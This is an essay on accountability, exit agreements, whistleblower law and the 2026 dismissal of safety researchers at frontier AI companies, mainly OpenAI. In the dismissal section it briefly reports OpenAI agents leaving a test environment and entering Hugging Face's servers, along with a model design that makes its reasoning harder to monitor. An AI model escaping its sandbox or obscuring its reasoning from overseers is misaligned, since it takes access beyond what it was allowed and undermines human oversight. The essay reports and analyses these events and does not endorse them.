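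Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about 25 people whose work included bringing ethics into AI products. They had the job title or the assignment but still met three obstacles. Product launches took priority. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships the interviewees depended on. As a result, the interviewees took on personal risk whenever they raised an issue, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

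Superalignment's history fits that account closely, including the reorganisation at the end. Neither study is a reliable guide to how common the problem is, because people with a frustrating story are more likely to volunteer for an interview. Both also predate much of the growth of frontier AI companies, whose researchers may have more bargaining power because competitors are eager to hire them. Leike had a new job within weeks, though a junior engineer on a work visa might take longer to find one.

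### The problem of many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, describes the "problem of many hands", in which many officials contribute to a harmful decision and each can plausibly say that somebody else was responsible. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, because that ignores what everyone else did, and blaming the whole group equally, because that treats the person who objected like the person who gave the order.

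In the compute refusals, for example, a manager who passed on a refusal hadn't necessarily made the decision. Each person who helped make it could say that they had turned down a single request in a busy quarter, so the promise could be broken without anyone deciding to break it. On Thompson's approach, a person who knew about the promise and repeatedly voted against the requests bears more responsibility than one who only passed on the refusals.

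Information can also get lost when many people share the work. OpenAI found that an internal team had seen early signs of the models' unauthorised behaviour in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant those signs were. The team may have thought security was somebody else's job, and the leaders could act only on the information they received.

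When Leike left OpenAI, he urged its staff to "ship" the cultural change the company needed, as Goldman (2024) reported. It helps when all staff care about safety, because the person who first sees a problem may work on any team. But if safety is everybody's duty at a company of 1,000 people, each can assume that someone else is dealing with it. After an accident, the executives can also blame the engineer who failed to speak up, although they chose the launch date and the budget.

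Those choices are the responsibility of the company as a whole. Only the company can owe the public enough testing, though an engineer can owe the company an honest report of what the tests found. To keep the company's responsibility from being lost because so many people are involved, it has to give a named executive the budget for safety work and the authority to delay a launch. The EU's code of practice already calls for people responsible for risk to have appropriate staff, money and computing power. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a training run, but its summary of those rules doesn't specify who can postpone a product.

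## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the promise of silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and warned them that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It also forbade them to reveal the promise. So when a former researcher said nothing about OpenAI's safety work, outsiders couldn't tell whether that person was satisfied with it or had signed the agreement.

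### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong whose authors include Adam Scholl. The post quotes three important terms:

- The employee would make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation.
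- The employee would "now and forever" keep the terms of the agreement completely confidential.
- An employee who broke the agreement would be liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported for the news site Vox that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. A ban on disparagement goes further than defamation law because it covers true statements that are already public.

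OpenAI's separation letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign or lose their vested equity, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then warned him in new papers that he wouldn't be able to sell his shares at the sales it organised.

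### What it cost to refuse

Startups often pay staff partly in equity, or shares of ownership in the company. The company grants the equity at hiring, and it "vests" over several years as the employee earns it. Vested equity is pay for work already done, and staff in the technology industry generally assume that nobody can take it back.

Suppose a researcher joins with 4,000 units worth $500 each, which vest evenly over four years, and resigns after two. The researcher has earned 2,000 units, worth $1 million, and gives up the other 2,000, as would happen at almost any company. If the researcher also has $200,000 in savings, refusing to sign puts five sixths of their $1.2 million at risk. Signing gives them nothing they hadn't already earned.

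OpenAI could apply nearly as much pressure without cancelling any equity, by barring people from selling it. Its shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so staff can usually sell only at a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges. A researcher with $1 million in equity who is shut out of these sales usually can't turn it into cash. The documents governing the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part. They also let it reduce anyone's vested equity to zero if it dismissed them.

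Signing carried a risk too, since a critical blog post could in theory lead to a claim for more than the equity was worth. One former employee signed, assuming that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later learned from lawyers that it was probably unenforceable. That may well be right, but relying on it was a big risk for someone with a week to decide.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

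Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical, according to a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*.

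On 11 May Daniel Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that the equity he was giving up made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Giving it up left him free only to criticise OpenAI, not to reveal its secrets, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied. He wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

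Piper's first story appeared on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. But Vox then published documents showing that in April 2023 Altman had signed the papers containing the threat to equity, and that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had signed a separation letter that stated it plainly. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but executives who sign a threat to their staff's savings are responsible for it even if they haven't read it.

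On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

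The release had gaps. Some emails stated only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves it free to enforce it later. One former employee was released from the ban on criticism but not from the secrecy clause, and so kept quiet about the release until OpenAI gave permission to mention it. Scholl and his co-authors estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported a release. The number released is probably much higher, since others may have stayed quiet for the same reason. OpenAI also didn't promise to admit everyone to future share sales. It said only that former staff had historically been eligible "regardless of where they work" and that it didn't expect this to change.

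### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also asked some departing staff to keep silent, though on milder terms. Neel Nanda, who left in mid-2022 after six months, disclosed that he had accepted cash in return for a non-disparagement clause and a promise to keep the agreement secret. The clause applied to both sides and allowed whistleblowing under British law. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

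Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote in 2024 that the company had never linked such clauses to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. Anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. He added that it would continue to honour mutual agreements. Nanda asked for a release and received one.

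McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade disclosure. Nanda's agreement supports Habryka's account, because it required both parties to keep its "terms and existence" confidential.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

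In June 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's agreements with staff. The complaint became public in July. They alleged that the agreements could penalise staff who raised concerns with federal regulators and made them give up government whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

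The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which bars anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. The rule is useful to AI staff but narrow. An engineer could invoke it to report that the company had falsely told investors it had run a safety test, but not to warn about a dangerous model if nobody had misled investors.

The whistleblowers' lawyer told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper couldn't establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). In August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed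 it. According to AIWI, neither the SEC nor OpenAI had announced an outcome by January 2026.

A later case suggests how small a fine might be. In May 2026 the SEC penalised the retailer Foot Locker for agreements that made former staff waive whistleblower rewards. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that Foot Locker paid $148,000 for 148 agreements, far less than companies had paid for similar violations in earlier years. At $1,000 each, the fine for 500 OpenAI agreements would be $500,000, half of what the researcher in the example alone stood to lose.

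### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, among them Kokotajlo, and two came from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, which asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

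1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will let current and former staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

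The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, and shouldn't release confidential information unnecessarily. Until a company had such a process, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline, but it didn't commit to the four principles. Google declined to comment. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI supported whistleblower protection in principle but thought the fourth principle would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could be "outright dangerous". He also feared it would damage trust, arguing that AI companies had long let employees warn publicly about catastrophic risk on the understanding that employees wouldn't share confidential information.

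Achiam had a point about the fourth principle, since the letter doesn't define when other processes have "failed". An employee might decide that these processes had failed just because the company listened and disagreed. The principle would be easier to accept if it applied only to serious dangers and an independent body could judge whether the company had dealt with the concern. His argument doesn't count against the first principle.

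### Keeping secrets and keeping quiet

A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from sharing particular information, while a non-disparagement clause bars them from criticizing the company, even if the criticism is based on a newspaper article. Employers have much better reasons to ask for confidentiality.

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one person who had access to them. Details of a model's dangerous abilities could also help criminals or hostile states reproduce them. These are good reasons to require staff to keep weights, unpublished methods and security weaknesses confidential, even after they leave.

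Candid debate inside the company also needs some secrecy. Researchers will be slower to admit doubts or mistakes if they expect a colleague to publish their messages. That justifies asking former staff not to quote private discussions. But it is a poor reason to hide a decision to skip a required safety test, because the public's interest in knowing about it far outweighs any embarrassment.

Defamation law already gives companies a remedy against damaging falsehoods, so a non-disparagement clause mainly adds a restriction on opinions and true statements. The usual defence of these clauses is that an angry former employee can tell a one-sided story that the company can't answer without discussing private personnel matters or risking a lawsuit. This does happen, and an ordinary business might reasonably pay to avoid it. But when a company's products could endanger the public, the clause also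 keeps information from people who never agreed to it.

OpenAI had no legitimate secret to protect by hiding the agreement itself. Hiding it made former employees' silence misleading, and some of them had moved to government bodies and organisations that evaluate AI models. A commenter on Scholl's post replied that people in such jobs usually avoid criticising companies anyway, to stay neutral. Even so, anyone relying on an evaluator's judgement of OpenAI should know whether the evaluator has promised not to criticise it.

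Dropping the ban on criticism leaves other barriers to speaking out. One signer who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote that confidentiality agreements and companies' informal power did more to discourage criticism than the ban did. For example, a company can become less willing to collaborate, or it can make life harder for a critic's former colleagues. An engineer who leaves after noticing that OpenAI skipped a safety test can now say that the company should test its models more carefully, but may still be unable to disclose the skipped test publicly.

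### Does a promise under financial pressure bind?

Pressure doesn't cancel every promise; people who accept jobs because they need the money still owe the work. It matters more whether the company offered something new or threatened to take something the person already had. OpenAI threatened to take equity that staff had earned as pay. A promise obtained that way has little moral force, and a person who signed doesn't have to give the equity back before speaking.

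OpenAI staff accepted equity under documents that required them to sign a "general release" when they left. The company could argue that they had therefore agreed to the exit terms, but a general release normally means giving up legal claims against the company, and few people would expect it to contain a lifelong ban on criticism. The secrecy clause also stopped former employees from warning new ones, and people can't fairly agree to a term that the company has prevented them from finding out about.

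Anthropic's agreement with Nanda is harder to justify breaking, because he received money he wasn't otherwise owed, had a lawyer, and got the same promise from the company. Someone in his position who wants to complain about poor management should first ask for a release, as he did, or offer to return the payment. If they know of a serious danger to the public, the promise should no longer bind them, because two parties can't bargain away everyone else's safety.

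Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is harder to judge. By his own account, OpenAI fired him just before his first equity vested, then offered him close to $1 million of it if he signed the exit papers, which he refused to do. Since he hadn't yet earned the equity, this was an offer rather than a threat. The offer would look much worse if OpenAI had timed the dismissal to gain that leverage, as Mowshowitz suspects, but nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information.

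Even a promise with little moral force can keep a conscientious person quiet. The signer at METR hadn't worried about financial penalties but wanted a reputation for honouring agreements, so that AI companies would trust METR's staff with confidential information. Companies shouldn't exploit that kind of integrity to protect their image.

Kokotajlo did more than duty required when he refused to sign the exit agreement. Nobody could fairly have demanded that he risk most of his family's wealth to keep a right he might never use, and the people who did sign did nothing shameful. A critic of the "Right to Warn" letter, writing for CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, underestimated what its signatories had to lose in arguing that they should speak out at once without waiting for protection, since clever people can always write books.

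### Restrictive terms in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their policies voluntarily, and US law still generally lets adults sign away their right to criticise an employer, with limited exceptions. Fortune (2024) noted that in California a non-disparagement clause can't stop an employee from speaking about discrimination, harassment or retaliation at work. An engineer whose company punished them for reporting a skipped test could describe the punishment, but the exception doesn't expressly cover the skipped test. SB 53 and other whistleblower laws override contracts for certain reports to the authorities, but not for conversations with journalists.

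Several companies have yet to make even a voluntary promise. In scores that AIWI reported in January 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic ten out of ten for stating explicitly that its agreements can't prevent safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google got seven. xAI got zero because it had published no such protection. Meta, which still enforces a non-disparagement agreement, also got zero. A former employee whose company has made no promise may have to consult a lawyer before saying in public that its safety testing is poor.

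## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Confidentiality rules also bind current staff at frontier AI companies, including those whose job is to talk to outsiders. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests a company's models or investigates its incidents. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with that evaluator. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns but has not publicly explained what the three did wrong.

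### From the Hugging Face incident to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers. The incident mainly involved a powerful research model that OpenAI used only internally. The company asked the nonprofit evaluator METR to examine how the agents had behaved. METR sent two of its staff and contracted Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they took no payment from OpenAI.

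The investigators published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI released its own 37-page account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a version of the same report, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. METR and Redwood also spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). People from both organisations therefore had more than one official reason to talk to OpenAI's staff.

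On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's new model, Astra. The model's design reportedly improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). That month its security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

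On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to expand outside evaluators' access to the company, which the researchers describe as a commitment to "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI was offering outsiders more access in the same month that it was investigating its own staff's contact with them. A company can sensibly do both if it wants information to leave through official channels rather than private ones, but it then has to make sure its staff know which channels are official.

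The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied any misconduct in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, dated 8 October and addressed to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. They added details in posts on X, which NPR quoted in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

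| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR; research on monitoring models' reasoning | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | The incident investigation; work with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents |
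| Wang | Co-leading a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He says he received no details and nothing in writing.

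OpenAI's public statements treat the three as a group. The first, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), accused them of handling information "outside established company procedures". On 7 October an unnamed research leader praised their contributions in a memo to staff and wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Two days later the company announced that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests the work with the evaluator was part of the problem, which fits what Korbak says he heard.

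The two sides agree on several points. Nobody disputes that Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Wang admits opening an email she wasn't meant to read. OpenAI says it supports the letter's three recommendations, which are to place outside safety auditors inside the company, keep models monitorable, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside ones.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether the researchers broke any rule, whether the rules were clear, and whether OpenAI gave its real reasons for dismissing them. OpenAI has not disclosed which policies it says they broke, what information they allegedly mishandled, or what each of them allegedly did. It did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

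On 22 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. Free Press Journal adds that OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its internal model designs. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

None of this proves that a secret left the company. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, so he probably knew about the kind of thing The Information described. That explains why OpenAI would want to question him, but other people must have known too. The researchers say they weren't the source and had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

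The evidence of retaliation is just as incomplete. All three had posted in September in favour of slowing frontier development or about safety concerns. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July staff statement on the same subject, so speaking out doesn't explain why the company dismissed these three. OpenAI may still have punished outspoken people for conduct it would have forgiven in others.

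On 11 October Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either side's account. On 23 October EconoTimes mentioned no lawsuit, official inquiry into the dismissals or new rules on contact with outsiders. OpenAI was then finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and promised details in the coming weeks.

### What staff owe an outside evaluator

The evaluator's contact inside a company has to help outsiders understand an incident without giving away secrets they don't need. These tasks can conflict in an ordinary conversation. If METR asks why an agent's written reasoning doesn't explain the agent's actions, a complete answer might include how OpenAI trained the model, which a competitor would want to know. The contact can stop to ask a lawyer, but not for every question when the investigators have only six days on site.

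Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". OpenAI says its policies are clear. Both could be right if OpenAI already had a clear rule against sharing confidential information but was still working out how that rule applied to investigators it had invited in.

Greenblatt's position makes it harder to say whether the Signal chats were part of the job. While he was investigating the incident for METR, OpenAI wanted its staff to talk to him. That permission presumably covered the incident, but it would not have covered the design of an unrelated new model, and it may have ended when the investigators published their report. The answer therefore depends on the chats' dates and contents, neither of which OpenAI has published.

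Helping an evaluator is usually a fair extra duty for staff who aren't the official contact. If an engineer's own work is being examined, the company can direct them to attend an interview during working hours, and California's Labor Code probably requires them to go. The evaluator, unlike the Federal Trade Commission, can't compel anyone to cooperate. An engineer may answer "I can't discuss that" but shouldn't give a false or misleading answer, because the public may rely on the evaluator's conclusions.

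An employee may also know something important that the evaluator hasn't asked about. An OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in late May, before the period METR was examining. Its members would have had no clear permission to volunteer this to METR, and no duty to risk their jobs by doing so. The right step was to tell the company's contact and ask OpenAI to widen the investigation. If OpenAI refused, it would be responsible for the gap.

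OpenAI's request to see personal phones was another extra duty, and a more intrusive one. Section 980 of the Labor Code restricts employers' access to their staff's personal messages but lets them request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. Someone who discusses company business on a private phone can't expect the company to ignore it. But the same phone may contain messages to a lawyer, a doctor or a regulator. A fair request would be limited to named contacts and dates, and an independent examiner could extract those chats without showing the company the rest.

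### Is telling an evaluator a protected disclosure?

California law probably wouldn't protect a report to METR. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect reports to public authorities and to certain people within the company, and METR is a private organisation. A lawyer could argue that METR had authority to investigate, but both laws require an internal investigator to be a fellow employee. Altman's promise of "employee-like access" wouldn't change that, since being able to read the same documents as an employee doesn't make an evaluator one.

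A researcher who gives METR evidence of a serious danger therefore takes a legal risk that they wouldn't take by giving the same evidence to the California Attorney General. This is awkward, because METR's staff may understand the evidence much better. Lawmakers could remove the risk by protecting disclosures to evaluators that a company has appointed, as long as the information falls within the evaluator's assignment. The company would lose little, since it chose the evaluator and can bind it to confidentiality.

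The three may have a stronger claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. They probably count as covered employees under SB 53, so the law would protect any warnings they gave managers about a specific and substantial danger, even though giving them was part of the job. A message that a particular model had become dangerously hard to monitor might qualify, but a general argument that the industry should agree on limits probably wouldn't.

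If the researchers sued and showed that a protected warning had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would find it very hard to meet its burden of proof without telling at least the court which policies and information were at issue.

### Fair notice before a dismissal

At-will employment lets a private company dismiss people without a warning or a hearing. Fairness requires more, especially when the company accuses someone of dishonesty or carelessness in a small field where most people will hear about it. Staff should be able to learn the rule before they break it. When the company suspects a breach, it should tell them what they allegedly did and listen to their answer before deciding.

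By these standards, the researchers' complaint is strongest where OpenAI gave no specifics. Korbak can't defend a conversation that nobody has identified. Wang's case should be easy to check, because IT would normally have a record of her requests and the executive would have her message. If those records support her account, dismissing her for that reason was indefensible. OpenAI may have other evidence against her, but she says it never told her of any.

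OpenAI has a better argument about the Signal chats. Its policy on raising concerns, published in January, treated the use of unapproved channels as misconduct, so staff had some notice that the channel mattered. Disappearing messages are also a bad idea during an investigation, whatever the rules. The company may have to give regulators its records of the incident, and it can't produce deleted messages. Those messages might also have cleared the researchers.

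People can have innocent reasons to use the feature, such as limiting what a thief could read on a stolen phone. If OpenAI had never told staff not to use Signal, a warning would have been the fair response to using it. Passing on a model's design is different, because any safety researcher would know without a special rule that this requires permission.

An employee who knows that a policy is still changing should ask before sharing anything doubtful and keep a record of the answer. The company should tell staff when it tightens the policy, and judge past conduct by the version in force at the time. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI instead treated what had been normal a month before as grounds for sudden dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is true without knowing what the conduct was.

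### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had made similar dismissals in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, and Silicon UK reported at the time that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

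Aschenbrenner later said that about six months before his dismissal, he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. He says that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about "planning for AGI in 2027-2028" (AGI is AI about as capable as people). That line was weak grounds for dismissal, since OpenAI's public plan for controlling superintelligence already ran to 2027.

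Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that a memo he had written about the company's security was the reason it was dismissing him rather than just warning him. Mowshowitz thought this sounded like retaliation against a whistleblower and had seen no denial of it. But only Aschenbrenner has described these conversations in detail, and as a dismissed employee he is not a neutral source.

In both years, OpenAI objected to contact with outside safety researchers. Aschenbrenner says he removed sensitive details before sharing his document, and the 2026 letter makes the same claim about Balesni. Both times, the people OpenAI dismissed had also been pressing it on safety or security. But Aschenbrenner was seeking comments on his own ideas, while Korbak was answering investigators OpenAI had invited. An employer owes clearer instructions to someone it assigns to talk to outsiders than to someone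 who does so on their own initiative.

The earlier case weakens any claim that the three had no warning, since they could have known that OpenAI might dismiss someone over a redacted document. But a disputed dismissal is a poor way to teach a rule, because staff can't tell which part of the conduct was the offence. OpenAI then had more than two years to write down how employees may work with outside researchers, but neither side has mentioned any such document.

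### Why staff hold back from outside reviewers

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists employee self-censorship among the practical obstacles to outside reviews. Employees may hold back because an honest answer could embarrass a manager or expose their own mistake, and the reviewer will be gone by their next performance review. They may also stay quiet because they aren't sure what is secret.

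But people sometimes say more to outsiders than to their bosses. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about compliance problems they had not shared with senior management, and a finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Their paper argues for such reviews, and one of its authors is affiliated with METR, but the point about outsiders is plausible and is much of the reason for bringing one in.

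The dismissals will probably make staff more guarded even if OpenAI was right about the misconduct. If all employees know is that METR's contact lost his job after talking to METR, their safest course is to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by describing the type of conduct it punished, without revealing the information itself. If it said, for example, that Korbak had given away a model's design, employees could avoid doing the same and keep talking to METR. The three say that former colleagues are already afraid to speak, which is likely, though nobody has published independent evidence of it.

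An evaluator may not notice that staff are holding back. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. That assurance about redactions is valuable, but METR couldn't give any about what employees had decided not to mention.

Homewood and colleagues suggest remedies including an internal liaison for the reviewers and a structured opening meeting between reviewers and staff. Korbak was OpenAI's liaison. A liaison won't reassure anyone else if their own job is at risk whenever a conversation goes too far.

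### The case for strict rules

OpenAI has strong reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders, even outsiders it trusts. A leaked design can save a competitor or a hostile state months of work, and the company can't take it back. Evaluators may work with several rival companies, so even an honest one has to remember which company each fact came from. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Those third parties included suppliers and contractors of all kinds, so the figure is weak evidence about safety evaluators, but it shows that giving outsiders access is risky.

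Individual employees are also poorly placed to judge what is safe to share. Details that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together, and somebody who has worked on a project for a year may forget which parts are still unknown outside the company. Balesni may have removed sensitive details with great care, but the person who wants to share a document shouldn't be the only one who decides what to cut.

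Private chats can damage the investigation as well. If a company's contact sends an investigator information that nobody else can see, colleagues can't correct it and readers can't know how it shaped the findings. The argument for private chats is that a company under investigation might hide something. An employee who believes the company is hiding something should be able to reach the evaluator without going through management, but both organisations should know the channel exists.

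Weeks earlier, authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a meeting room used by executives, Free Press Journal reports. The allegation has no reported connection with the three researchers, but it helps explain why the company's security staff were strict.

Strict confidentiality rules can even make a company more open. Executives will show evaluators more if they trust that it will stay confidential, and after a leak they may limit the next evaluator to a few documents in a locked room. OpenAI may also be right not to publish everything it found, because describing a leaked secret can reveal it to more people, but that doesn't justify withholding the accusation from the person accused.

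### What written authorisation would have settled

Most of this dispute is about what the researchers had permission to do. OpenAI could have answered that on a single page at the start of METR's investigation, covering:

- the people on each side, including contractors such as Greenblatt, and the date on which their role ends;
- the subjects and documents they may discuss, and any that are off limits, such as the designs of unreleased models;
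- the approved channels, and how long everyone must keep their messages;
- a named person who can settle doubtful cases the same day;
- a promise that an honest mistake within the assignment will lead to a correction before any punishment.

OpenAI could have changed the page every day while the policies were developing, as long as everyone received the new version. The page would also have strengthened OpenAI's case. If Korbak had signed a page that forbade sharing model designs and using Signal, and had then sent a model's design over Signal, OpenAI would have had little trouble explaining his dismissal.

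Balesni needed a different document because his work involved other companies and had no fixed end. He says board members and senior executives knew about the work and supported it. An email from one of them saying which organisations he could talk to and who had to clear his drafts would have protected him far better than a general understanding that his superiors approved. He could reasonably have asked for that email, though the executives should have offered it.

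Even with authorisation, it would be unclear who spoke to The Information, and Wang's case would still depend on what IT did with her request.

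## Recording staff to train AI at xAI and Meta

OpenAI asked to see its researchers' personal phones because it suspected a leak. Two other frontier AI companies have recorded their staff purely to get training data for their products. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked workers for recordings of their faces and voices. In 2026 Meta began recording what its American employees typed and clicked.

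### Faces and voices at xAI

xAI employs people it calls AI tutors, who train its chatbot Grok through tasks such as rating its answers. In April 2025 a company lawyer, Lily Lim, told a group of them that xAI was developing avatars for Grok's users to talk to. It needed biometric data from staff to teach the avatars to "act and appear like human beings", according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*. The account comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reviewed a recording of the meeting.

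The project was code-named Skippy. xAI told the tutors to sign a release letting it use, copy and share their likenesses and voices anywhere in the world without paying royalties. *xAI used employee biometric data to train Elon Musk’s AI girlfriend* reports that the licence was "perpetual" and "sub-licensable". One of the avatars was Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion that xAI introduced in July 2025.

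Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’* reports that a later notice to tutors described recording audio or joining video sessions as a job requirement. It also reports that xAI denies forcing anyone. Both could be true if xAI let tutors decline in practice, but the notice gave them little reason to expect that they could.

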